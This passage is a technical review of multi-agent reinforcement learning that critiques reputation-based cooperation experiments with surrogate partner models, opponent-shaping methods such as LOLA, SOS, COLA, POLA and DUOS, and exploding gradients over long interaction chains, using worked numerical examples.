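For the same reason, an accurate surrogate doesn't guarantee a small error in the gradient. Lin and colleagues state that the bias is bounded by the largest prediction error along the episode, multiplied by 0.25 for each link in the chain. But a surrogate with an error of 0.012 × sin(100a) is never off by more than 0.012, while its slope can be off by as much as 1.2. The factor of 0.25 is the steepest slope of a plain sigmoid, and some of the partners in their experiments are steeper. One changes its gift by up to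 1.25 per unit of the recipient's reputation.

### One cooperator and one defector

All the partners in the experiments follow fixed rules. Besides Stern Judging and ProudCoop, there is AllDefector, which never gives, and HybridCoop, which gives

1/(1 + e^(−10(0.5·own + 0.5·recipient − 0.5))),

where "own" and "recipient" are the two reputations. If both are 1, HybridCoop gives 0.99, and if both are 0.5 it gives 0.5. AllDefector, ProudCoop and HybridCoop rate others by Simple Standing, a rule under which only refusing a recipient in good standing earns a bad rating. The learner can therefore refuse a known defector without damage to its own reputation.

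In the main task, the learner trains its action and signal policies together, with one HybridCoop and one AllDefector as partners, b = 10 and c = 1. To do well, it should give to HybridCoop and not to AllDefector. It should also rate HybridCoop highly, because HybridCoop gives less when its own reputation is low. The reference payoff of (b − c)/4 = 2.25 per interaction corresponds to full cooperation with HybridCoop and no giving in either direction with AllDefector.

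| Method | Payoff per interaction | Runs in which both policies vary with their input |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity gradient, true partner functions | 2.24 ± 0.09 | 4 of 5 |
| Reciprocity gradient, surrogates | 2.225 ± 0.028 | 20 of 20 |
| DPG | 1.81 ± 0.13 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 1.55 ± 0.11 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 1.54 ± 0.10 | 0 of 10 |

The result with surrogates is consistent across runs, and hiding the partners' policies barely reduced performance. The comparison with DPG, DDPG and TD3 is harder to interpret. These methods had 625 real episodes instead of 1,000, but that probably matters little, since TD3 with a larger budget still earned only 1.57. The learning rates may matter more. The reciprocity gradient trained its signal policy at a rate 100 times higher than its action policy, and the only rate listed for the other methods' policies is the lower one. The other methods' critics also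 received only the input to the current decision, not the reputations of the whole group.

It is unclear what the standard methods learned. Lin and colleagues write in the main text that TD3 learned to give almost nothing, but in an appendix that all three methods gave almost everything to everyone. A payoff of 1.54 is consistent with either account, since HybridCoop would have to give about 0.62 on average if the learner gave nothing, or about 0.82 if it gave everything.

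### Can a learner beat the reference?

The reference of 2.25 is the payoff of one particular policy, and a learner can do better. If the learner gives HybridCoop 0.6 instead of 1, it saves 0.1 per interaction. HybridCoop rates the smaller gift at about 0.73, which lowers the learner's reputation. By HybridCoop's formula, this reduces its gifts by only about 1%, which lowers the learner's payoff by 0.02. Once reputations have settled, the learner earns about 2.31, compared with 2.23 for full cooperation. If a reputation is the plain average of past ratings, giving nothing to anyone also earns about 2.31, as long as the learner rates HybridCoop high and the defector low.

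The trained agent's 2.225 is close to the best payoff, but full cooperation is not the best response to these partners because HybridCoop is too generous to punish a partner that cooperates little.

When ProudCoop replaced HybridCoop, the reciprocity gradient earned 2.34, DDPG 2.39 and TD3 2.37, which confirms that the reference is not an upper bound. The learners must have been exploiting ProudCoop, as in the discrete game, rather than cooperating constantly, as the paper claims. An agent that gives fully to both partners loses 1 in half of its interactions and receives at most 10 in a quarter of them, so it can earn at most 2.0, while an agent that gives nothing can earn up to 2.5. This is also a task in which a constant policy does well, and the reciprocity gradient has no advantage over DDPG or TD3.

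The main result holds in larger groups. With about half the partners cooperating, the payoff was between 1.90 and 2.32 in groups of 5 to 30. Most of that variation comes from rounding the number of cooperators, which shifts the reference between 2.0 and 2.37. In these runs, one pair of networks serves as the surrogate for every partner, and a short list of numbers identifies each partner. Lin and colleagues describe the parameter count as independent of group size, although the count of identifying numbers grows with the group. They report results from the best checkpoint of each run.

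Success against Stern Judging partners in larger groups is weaker evidence about surrogates. The learner earned 4.17 to 4.26, compared with a reference of 4.5, by giving to everyone. Nearly everybody in those groups has a good reputation, so the learner has little reason to discriminate.

### Strict judges and misleading replays

In a group of three, Stern Judging partners were the hardest case for the surrogates. These partners punish generosity toward someone with a bad reputation, so the learner has to give to recipients with good reputations and refuse the others. The learner trained only its action policy and rated each gift at its actual size.

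| Partner functions | Runs that learned to discriminate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| True functions | 5 of 5 | 3.25 |
| Surrogates, refitted throughout | 1 of 3 | 2.56 |
| The same, with some noise added to the learner's gifts | 0 of 3 | 2.71 |
| Surrogates fitted after random exploration, then frozen | 7 of 10 | 2.81 |

The same problem arose in the two-round example, where the agent always gave 0.5. Once the learner gives generously and has a good reputation, nearly all its new data come from that situation. The surrogates then have little evidence about what would happen if it refused someone, which the gradient depends on. In the last row, the learner first plays 100 episodes with random gifts, fits the surrogates to those episodes, and never refits them. These runs also had more noise, a lower learning rate and longer training, so random exploration and frozen surrogates may not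 account for all of the improvement.

Lin and colleagues say this procedure recovers 94% of the payoff obtained with the true functions, but that figure covers only the seven successful runs out of ten, which averaged 3.06. The other three fell back on constant policies and earned about 2.22. Across all ten runs, the procedure recovers 87%.

In these runs, payoffs were also about 1.0 higher per interaction in replays with surrogates than in real play. When the surrogates were refitted during training, the gap was only 0.1 to 0.3. The gap stayed roughly constant, which makes it harmless to training, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change its gradient. Its cause still matters to anyone who wants to trust a replay.

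The paper attributes the gap to small errors that accumulate over about 50 interactions, because the trained policy stays near the boundary between giving and refusing, where the surrogates' outputs are slightly too high. Errors may well accumulate, but the gap was already there before the first policy update, when training had not yet changed the policy. The surrogates were also never off by more than 0.012 on a grid of test inputs. The gap could also come from the noise added to the learner's gifts in real play, since strict judges would punish erratic gifts and the replay may have left the noise out. Replaying the same meetings with the true partner functions would help settle this, because any gap that remained could not come from the surrogates.

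The paper reports conflicting results for learning ratings alone. In this task the learner gives each recipient an amount equal to its reputation and trains only its signal policy, with ProudCoop and AllDefector as partners. The cost is raised to 5, which lowers the reference to 1.25. One table gives the payoff with surrogates as 0.82 ± 0.40, and another, apparently for the same setup, gives 1.20 ± 0.05. Both are averages over five runs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This matters for the main comparison, with DPG, which earned 0.76 on this task. The reciprocity gradient does clearly better if the higher figure is right, but the lower figure is hard to distinguish from DPG's.

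### Why ratings get a weak gradient

In the main task, the signal policy's gradient was only 0.042 times as large as the action policy's. Lin and colleagues argue that the structure of the derivative predicts this, and they use it to justify the 100-fold difference in learning rates. But their formulas suggest the opposite. A rating enters someone's reputation through two factors, while a gift passes through three, including the recipient's rating rule. The signal policy also affects both partners' reputations, whereas the action policy affects only the learner's own. If longer chains meant weaker gradients, the signal policy should have the larger gradient.

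A more likely reason is that giving directly reduces the learner's reward, which affects the action gradient in every round in which the learner gives, whatever the partners do. Ratings don't affect reward directly, so their entire gradient comes through later behaviour. Measuring the action gradient without the direct effect of giving would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report that measurement.

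A second version of the main task allows each ordered pair to meet only once per episode, so the learner gives to HybridCoop once and HybridCoop gives to the learner once. Payoff fell from 2.21 to 1.81, and the signal policy became constant in all seven runs. The ratio of the signal gradient to the action gradient fell from 0.042 to 0.003, as the signal gradient became about five times smaller and the action gradient more than doubled.

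Lin and colleagues present this as a drawback that their analysis predicts, because the change removes a feedback loop between repeated partners. For this group, the order of events supports a stronger conclusion. The learner rates HybridCoop right after receiving its gift, and HybridCoop will never give to it again, so a good rating comes too late to benefit the learner. As in the three-agent episode, it can also reduce the learner's reward if it raises a later gift. A bad rating for the defector is still useful, since it helps to justify a refusal. A learner that gives everyone the same low rating therefore loses nothing, and a constant signal policy need not mean that training failed.

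The comparison with 2.25 also makes the lower payoff look worse than it is. Reputations start at random values in this task. Half the time, HybridCoop gives to the learner before anyone has rated HybridCoop, and a third of the time it does so before the learner has given anything. HybridCoop's formula implies that no policy can earn more than about 2.07 on average, even if every rating before HybridCoop gives is perfect and the learner loses nothing by giving. The standard methods earned between 1.38 and 1.55.

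In all of these experiments, the partners' rules stay the same in every episode. The paper lists a planned group of experiments in which all three agents learn, but reports no results for that group. Refitting the surrogates would let an agent follow a partner that changes slowly. But the surrogates are frozen whenever the agent computes its gradient, so the agent would still be a naive learner when its partner learns.

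## Differentiating through a partner's learning

When a partner learns, an agent's behaviour changes the rewards the partner learns from, so the partner starts the next episode with different parameters. The agent can include this effect in its gradient by adding the partner's update to the computation graph and differentiating through it.

### One gift and one update

A game with one parameter per player shows what this adds. The partner donates an amount g, and the agent donates back a share r of it. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent's value V₁ and the partner's value V₂ are

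V₁ = 3g − rg and V₂ = 3rg − g.

Suppose r = 0.5 and g = 0.2. The derivative of V₁ with respect to r is −g = −0.2, so a naive agent learns to return less. The derivative of V₂ with respect to g is 3r − 1 = 0.5, so a partner with learning rate η = 0.1 raises its gift by 0.05.

The size of that increase, Δg = η(3r − 1), depends on r. An agent that knows this can maximise its value after the partner's update, which is (3 − r)(g + Δg). The computation graph gains a chain of new edges:

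r → partner's gradient → partner's new gift → agent's reward.

The derivative with respect to r now has three parts:

| Effect of a higher r | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The agent returns more of the current gift | −0.20 |
| The agent returns more of the extra gift | −0.05 |
| The partner learns to give more | 0.3 × 2.5 = +0.75 |

In the last row, 0.3 is the slope of Δg in r, and 2.5 is how much the agent keeps of each extra unit. The total is positive (0.50), so the agent learns to return more. If the partner is fixed, η is zero and only the first row remains.

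If the assumed learning rate η is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the total is −0.13 and the agent returns less, because the partner would learn too slowly to make up for the reward the agent gives up by returning more.

The partner may gain nothing from being shaped. If both players keep updating at a rate of 0.1 and the partner remains naive, they spiral toward r = 1/3 and g = 0.8, where the agent earns 2.13 and returns just enough for the partner to break even. If the partner also differentiates through the agent's updates, they settle near r = 0.48 and g = 0.71, where the agent earns 1.80 and the partner 0.31. If both players are naive, they end up with no gifts.

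### The LOLA gradient

Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, applies this idea to policies with any number of parameters. The agent has parameters θ₁, the partner has θ₂, and the agent assumes that the partner will take one naive gradient step:

Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ denote derivatives with respect to each player's parameters. The agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), whose gradient is

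∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁,

with both derivatives of V₁ taken at the partner's updated parameters. The mixed second derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how each of the agent's parameters changes each component of the partner's gradient. In the gift game it is the number 3.

Foerster and colleagues originally used an approximation. They expanded the agent's value to first order,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁,

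and differentiated the product only through Δθ₂. This drops the term (∇₁∇₂V₁)Δθ₂, which is the −0.05 in the gift game, so their rule gives 0.55 there instead of 0.50.

Later versions of LOLA restored this term, and some also replaced the expansion with the exact expression. The expansion uses slopes all taken at the partner's current parameters, so it becomes less accurate as the assumed step grows. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found in *COLA* that using the exact expression changed the learned behaviour in only one of their games, chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Agents using the expansion crashed, while agents using the exact expression swerved.

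The code must compute the partner's gradient without detaching it from the computation graph. If the players choose actions at random, the mixed derivative is the average of the partner's total reward multiplied by both players' scores (the gradients of their actions' log-probabilities). DiCE can estimate this average automatically, but the estimate is noisy because it multiplies two scores.

### Tit-for-tat between selfish learners

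Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns −1 per round under steady mutual cooperation and −2 under mutual defection. Naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with sampled ones. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exact-gradient test in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and got −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

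Foerster and colleagues report that 81% of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8% of naive learners. The naive learners almost never cooperated, so these percentages can't be the share of pairs that ended in cooperation.

The mixed derivative explains why this strategy emerges. The exact gradient gives an agent no credit for teaching its partner to cooperate through reciprocity. LOLA's extra term adds that credit by including the effect of the agent's reciprocity on the partner's next update.

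Foerster and colleagues also paired different learners. Each cell gives the agent's payoff per round, then the partner's:

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule its partner uses. A naive partner also does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, though it gains less than the LOLA agent does. A second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, earned only −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so the extra foresight didn't help here.

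To get these results, an agent needs to know its partner's policy, its payoffs and how it learns. The agent can replace the policy with a model fitted to the partner's actions, but it still has to know the other two. In a grid game where taking the other player's coins hurts that player, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to model each other. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately.

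### The tandem game

Two LOLA agents make a mistake about each other, because each assumes that the other is naive. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, designed a game in which this is costly. Two riders face opposite directions on a tandem and choose forces x and y. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

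Each rider wants to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces, x and y, don't roughly cancel. Naive learners stop at x + y = 1, where neither can reduce its own loss by a small change in force. The pair's combined loss is lowest at x + y = 0.5, so naive learners already push too hard.

LOLA agents pedal even harder, because each one's update assumes that the other will respond by learning to ease off. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, and their average loss rises from 0 to 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

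They first considered detaching Δθ₂, which gives an older method they named LookAhead. The agent still anticipates the partner's step but no longer tries to influence it. In the gift game, this leaves −0.20 − 0.05 = −0.25. LookAhead agents stay at x + y = 1, because the anticipated step is zero there. But they mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Their solution, stable opponent shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at each update. It reduces p when the term would turn the update against LookAhead's direction or when the naive gradients are close to zero. Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to stable fixed points if it starts near them and the learning rate is small enough. In their experiments, SOS matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and returned to an average loss of 0 in the tandem game.

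*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) shows a drawback of this caution with an ultimatum game. One player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour, and the other can reject the unfair split, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept more often, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder with a high enough assumed learning rate can learn to refuse, because refusals teach the proposer to be fair. An SOS responder can't learn this because it has only one parameter, so its update must have the same sign as LookAhead's, which always favours accepting.

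SOS also loses to LOLA in the tandem game. Two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent earns more by exploiting an SOS agent. Hutter points out that the people who deploy the agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose an algorithm.

### Does a correct model of the partner help?

Earlier work suggested that LOLA's arrogance came from its wrong assumption about the partner. If so, two agents with correct assumptions about each other should stop overshooting.

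One way to correct the assumption is to add levels, so that an agent of order n models its partner as an agent of order n − 1. But the updates may not converge as n increases. Willi and colleagues show that in the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, the order-n update is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y), which grows without limit.

Their own method, consistent LOLA or COLA, looks for the end result directly. It trains two neural networks, f₁ and f₂, to output the players' updates and penalises any difference between the two sides of

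f₁ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂),

where α is both the learning rate and the assumed learning rate. If both equations hold, each agent's update is the right one given the other's actual update. Computing them takes no more than second derivatives.

Correct assumptions about how the partner learns did not remove the arrogance. Willi and colleagues prove that, in the tandem game, no linear solution of these equations preserves more than one of the stable fixed points, and COLA also moved away from those points in their experiments. So the problem seems to come from shaping itself.

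COLA also converged at learning rates where LOLA failed, and at a high rate it was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split in the ultimatum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with every method defected at a learning rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, COLA agents earned close to the maximum joint payoff by playing a noisy version of tit-for-tat.

This is weaker evidence about consistency than it looks, because COLA solved its equations poorly in the prisoner's dilemma. At the low rate, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA, which is not designed to be consistent.

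### The same policy in different parameters

LOLA's update also depends on how a program happens to store a policy. Suppose the program in the gift game stores the partner's gift as half of a parameter u, so that g = u/2. Nothing about the partner's current behaviour changes. But its gradient with respect to u is half as large, and each change in u moves the gift by only half as much. One learning step at the same rate therefore changes the gift by a quarter of the previous amount. The agent's derivative falls from 0.50 to

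−0.2 − 0.0125 + 0.1875 = −0.025,

and the agent now learns to return less.

LOLA's update depends on the partner's parameters, which is a serious problem when the agent can't see them. The agent can infer from behaviour how the partner acts, but many sets of parameters produce the same actions, and LOLA gives different updates for them.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested how the way a policy is parameterized affects LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat when each policy was a table of five probabilities. It never found tit-for-tat when the researchers mixed the table's parameters with an invertible linear transformation, even though the transformed parameters could still represent every policy. With neural networks, LOLA often failed when the benefits of cooperation were small.

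POLA measures the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour. The agent picks the new policy that maximises its value minus a penalty for the difference between the old and new action probabilities, assuming that its partner updates in the same way. Policies that behave identically before an update then behave identically after it, as long as each maximum is unique.

Solving this exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many small gradient steps. Their agents learned tit-for-tat when their policies were neural networks and, in most runs, when they used the transformed table. They also learned to reciprocate in the coin game and when they used recurrent networks that took in the whole history of play. These agents cooperated with each other but defected against a partner that always defected. Modelling the partner from its actions worked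 almost as well as seeing its parameters. But POLA needs many simulated episodes for each update. It also doesn't make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and COLA still depends on the parameters.

### Paying a partner to learn

In all the methods above, an agent shapes its partner through its ordinary actions. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a separate neural network for this purpose, which rewards other agents based on what they do.

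In the simplest example, one agent can earn a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever, which reduces that second agent's reward by 1. If the first agent offered the second a reward of 2, pulling the lever would be worthwhile. An ordinary learner has trouble discovering this because it gives up the reward within one episode, while the recipient may change its behaviour only many updates later.

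The method closes this gap by differentiating through the recipient's update:

1. The agents play an episode, and each recipient updates its policy using its own rewards plus the payments it received.
2. The agents play another episode with the new policies.
3. Each giver differentiates its own reward in the second episode through the recipients' new parameters, back to the payments in the first. It also subtracts a cost for what it paid.

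The recipient's total reward is a sum that includes the payments, so the derivative of its update with respect to a payment is just the learning rate times the score of the recipient's actions, discounted for later payments. The giver waits until the recipient has made this update, whereas LOLA has to predict its partner's update.

Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma without memory. Neither player can respond to earlier moves in this game, so the rewards the agents give each other, rather than reciprocity, sustain the cooperation. The method requires an environment where agents can reward each other, and each agent must know or model how the others learn.

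### Agents that can read each other

Hutter applies LOLA and SOS to agents that can predict each other's decisions. The agents play a single round, so they can't respond to past behaviour. Instead, each agent has a rule for responding to the move it predicts the other will make.

If both agents always relied on predictions, neither could reach a decision. Each must therefore act independently with a probability of at least 0.001, which ends the chain of predictions. This chain plays much the same role as the earlier rounds of a repeated game, and the action probabilities also come from a geometric series of matrices.

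Naive learners still learn to defect under these conditions, but Hutter found that LOLA and SOS led robustly to cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Chicken was much harder. It has two equilibria, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. When each agent tries to shape the other's learning to reach its own preferred equilibrium, both can end up driving straight, the worst outcome for each.

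### Shaping without the derivative

An agent can account for a partner's learning without differentiating through it by applying the score-function estimator to an episode long enough to contain the partner's updates. In the gift game, if an agent varied r at random, larger gifts would tend to follow higher values of r, so the agent would learn to return more.

Several methods work this way. In model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), each move in the long game is the choice of a policy for the next match. SHAPER and Meulemans and colleagues' COALA-PG use networks with memory of earlier matches, so their behaviour can change as the partner learns. Lee and colleagues note that all three methods store what they learn about shaping in a black-box network, which has to be retrained for each game.

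LOQA and Advantage Alignment stay closer to LOLA, but they replace its simulated update with estimates of how valuable different actions are to the partner. They therefore don't have to differentiate through the partner's learning step, though they still need information about the partner whenever they update.

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, learns an update rule. After each match of 20 rounds, a small network takes a record of the match and outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating in each of five situations: the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous one. Once trained, the network uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it observed, without access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

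The method avoids differentiating through learning because small changes can grow over a long series of updates until the derivative explodes, and here the series includes the partner's updates too. Instead, it adds random noise to the rule's decisions during training and reinforces the variations that were followed by higher rewards. Each training run covers 100 matches. To reduce the noise in the estimate, the method compares each of four runs from the same starting policies with the average of the other three.

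### Which earlier results hold up

Before comparing DUOS with its rivals, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the rivals' published results. For the prisoner's dilemma, they report:

| Method | Target | Result | In their tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.06, with −1.98 for naive learners | −1.04 and −1.98 | Yes |
| POLA, exact version | Two published results | Both reproduced | Yes, with a modelled partner |
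| M-FOS | −0.51, with −2.14 for its naive partner | About −0.48 and −2.17 | Yes |
| SHAPER | At least 3.15 | 2.97 | Yes, with a warning |
| COALA-PG, naive partners | At least 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | Yes |
| COALA-PG, mixed partners | Recovery of at least 0.5 | 0.035 | No |
| LOQA | 2 of 3 runs | 1 of 3, or 0 of 3 with the released settings | No |
| Advantage Alignment | The published policy | 0 of 6 runs | No |

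The rows use different payoff scales, so their numbers aren't comparable. There is also reason for some caution about the failures, because Lee and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, although they wrote down the pass criteria before running the checks. Neither COALA-PG nor Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma experiment has released code, so the failures could come from errors in Lee and colleagues' reconstructions.

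### Cooperation or exploitation

In the tournament's prisoner's dilemma, each player receives a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The last column below shows each method's score against a copy of itself, scaled so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Method | Its payoff against a naive learner | Naive learner's payoff | Score against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
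| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 | 0.09 |

A naive learner does almost as well as LOLA when the two are paired, but against DUOS it does worse than it would under permanent mutual defection. By the last match against DUOS, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%.

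DUOS gets this result by changing its policy over time. When Lee and colleagues restarted the naive learner against DUOS's final policy, held fixed, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. It must have learned to cooperate under the earlier policies, before DUOS began to exploit it. When DUOS is paired with a copy of itself, however, both cooperate in 99.8% of rounds by the end.

POLA's low score against itself seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results, but it may reflect how little training POLA gets in the tournament. Each pairing lasts only 50 matches, so POLA and LOLA have about 50 updates to learn from scratch, while the other four methods in the table are trained beforehand.

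M-FOS provides the clearest evidence that the choice of training partners matters. The tournament version, trained against naive learners, exploits them but fails to cooperate with itself. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS increasingly against other M-FOS learners, pairs averaged 2.99, which is almost full cooperation. In chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER, both trained against naive learners, mostly crashed when they played each other. They scored 0.06 and 0.26, whereas each would have scored 3 if both had swerved.

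DUOS spent 40% of its initial training with copies of itself, and in those matches each copy's objective was the average of both payoffs. Lee and colleagues argue that because the copies share one rule, raising the average in a symmetric game also raises each copy's expected payoff. That is reasonable if a developer expects the agent to meet copies of itself. But DUOS's cooperation with itself then comes partly from a shared objective, whereas LOLA agents that play tit-for-tat with each other each maximise only their own reward.

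DUOS had the highest average score over the tournament's five games, but it did not learn to shape its partners in every one. In the coin game, its rule could only rescale an ordinary policy-gradient step, and the trained rule left that step almost unchanged. DUOS finished third of five in that game, behind SHAPER and M-FOS.

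## Long histories: vanishing and exploding derivatives, memory and truncation

In a long game, an early gift can affect much later rewards only through chains of reactions. By the path sum, each chain contributes the product of its sensitivities, which are the slopes of the individual reactions. If every reaction in a chain has the same sensitivity, the product changes quickly with length:

| Sensitivity of each reaction | After 5 reactions | After 20 reactions |
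|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00098 | 0.0000000000009 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 1.25 | 3.05 | 86.7 |

With slopes of 0.25, the effect is so small that a program using 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, gets the same answer whether or not it adds this term to the −1 from giving the gift. If the slopes stayed at 1.25, a change of 0.01 in the first gift would change the twentieth reaction by 0.87.

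### Several agents reacting at once

In a group, the sensitivities of one round form a matrix, and a chain of reactions over several rounds is a product of these matrices. Suppose each extra unit one agent gives makes every other agent give 0.3 units more in the next round. With N agents, each round multiplies the total change by 0.3(N − 1). For three agents the factor is 0.6, so after 20 rounds 0.00004 of the change remains. For five agents the factor is 1.2, so after 20 rounds the change is 38 times its original size, although no single reaction is stronger than 0.3. If the agents reacted to the average gift of the others, the factor would be 0.3 in a group of any size.

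Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) analyze such products by their eigenvalues in *Gradients are Not All You Need*. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it. Here the largest eigenvalue is 0.3(N − 1). If the matrix is the same in every round, derivatives eventually shrink when all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, and can explode when one is larger.

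Checking each round separately can mislead when agents take turns. Suppose the first agent gives 1.25 times the second agent's last gift in odd rounds, and the second gives 1.25 times the first's in even rounds. In each round one gift changes and the other carries over, so each round's matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 1, which suggest no growth. Yet two rounds together multiply a change by 1.25² ≈ 1.56. The eigenvalues of the product of all the rounds' matrices show this growth, and Metz and colleagues track those too.

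### Does every link shrink the derivative to a quarter?

For surrogates, the bias bound of Lin and colleagues uses 0.25 for each link, which is the steepest slope of the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) with respect to z. But z depends on the input, usually through a weight, and the weight multiplies the slope. The steepest slope with respect to the input is 1 for a weight of 4 and 2.5 for a weight of 10.

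A weight of 5 on each reputation gives HybridCoop its slope of up to 1.25. For Stern Judging, the slope of the rating in the gift x, given a recipient with reputation y, is

(β/2) · [1 − tanh²(β(x − 0.5))] · tanh(β(y − 0.5)).

The number β sets how sharply the rule separates good from bad. At β = 5, the value used in the experiments, the rule's slope can't exceed 2.5, and it reaches 2.47 for a gift of 0.5 to a recipient in perfect standing. Simple Standing is about as steep.

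A full link from one reputation to another contains both a gift and a rating. If HybridCoop has reputation 0 and gives to a recipient with reputation 1, the gift is 0.5, where both curves are steep. With Simple Standing as the rating rule, the product of their slopes is about 3.1, more than 12 times the assumed factor.

Averaging then reduces it. If a reputation is the plain average of m ratings, a new rating has weight 1/m, so even this steep link falls below 0.25 once the record holds 13 ratings. But averaging also makes each rating last longer. In a moving average that keeps a share λ of the old reputation, a rating's weight starts at 1 − λ and is multiplied by λ at each later update. These weights add up to 1, so in a long game most of the influence arrives later instead of disappearing.

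Lin and colleagues tried different memory lengths with partners that give in proportion to reputation. The agent earned 4.36 per interaction when only the latest rating counted, 4.29 with the last three, and 4.26 with the full record. The researchers attribute the decline to slower feedback and dilution. But the best policy here is to give everything, whatever the memory length. The lower payoffs may only reflect that a good reputation takes longer to build when old ratings still count, so they don't measure how much the gradient shrank.

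The paper's evidence on dilution in larger groups is also unclear. In a group of N, the learner is only one of the N − 1 agents who rate a given partner. The paper attributes lower payoffs to this when the learner trains only its ratings and half its partners are ProudCoop. But in the groups with exactly half, the payoff rose from 0.65 with 5 agents to 0.85 with both 15 and 25, while the learner's share of the ratings fell from 1/4 to 1/24. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for three agents, and if the lower one, 0.82, is right, there is hardly any drop to explain. My best guess is that in the larger groups, the other agents' ratings keep ProudCoop cooperating.

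### A gradient that almost never appears

For a recipient in perfect standing, the Stern Judging curve rises by only 0.97 as the gift goes from 0 to 1, so it can't be steep for every gift. Its average slope is 0.97, while its steepest is 2.47. This difference grows enormously over a long chain.

Suppose two agents take turns, and each applies this curve to the gift it just received to decide what to give back. A first gift of exactly 0.5 produces 0.5 forever. Anything slightly larger leads to gifts of about 0.99, and anything slightly smaller to gifts of about 0.01. The derivative with respect to the first gift is:

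| First gift | After 4 replies | After 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 37 | About 70 million |
| 0.51 | 20 | Less than 10⁻¹⁵ |

Now suppose the first gift varies randomly around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent's reward is the twentieth reply. Raising the mean of the first gift increases the average reward at a rate of 3.9. The pathwise gradient has the correct average, but almost all of it comes from first gifts within a ten-millionth of 0.5, which occur in fewer than one episode in a million. In practice, the sampled derivatives would almost all be close to zero. Their average would also be close to zero, with a small standard error, wrongly indicating that the first gift doesn't affect the reward.

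The score-function estimator avoids this problem here because it uses only the positive correlation between first gifts and final replies. With a baseline of 0.5, about 60 episodes reduce its standard error to a tenth of the true derivative.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem "empirical bias". The estimator is unbiased, but any sample of realistic size looks biased, and the low variance within the sample makes the error hard to notice.

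### Evidence from simulated physics

Most experiments on long chains of derivatives come from physics simulators, where a collision corresponds to a steep reaction. Researchers differentiate through these simulators to recover a material's properties from video, for example, or to design a robot's body together with its controller. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both uses.

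Metz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The loss changed smoothly with the policy's parameters over a few steps, but over many steps tiny parameter changes altered the loss sharply. Averaging over random actions smoothed the loss again, but the variance of the pathwise gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps. The size of the weights mattered, as it does for the 0.25 claim. A randomly initialised policy had eigenvalues well above 1 and exploding gradients, and multiplying all its weights by 0.01 eliminated both.

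Another of their experiments more closely resembles an agent differentiating through a partner's learning. They differentiated through the training of a small neural network to improve the rule that trained it. The variance grew only modestly for some versions of the rule but exploded for others. Lee and colleagues avoided this risk in DUOS.

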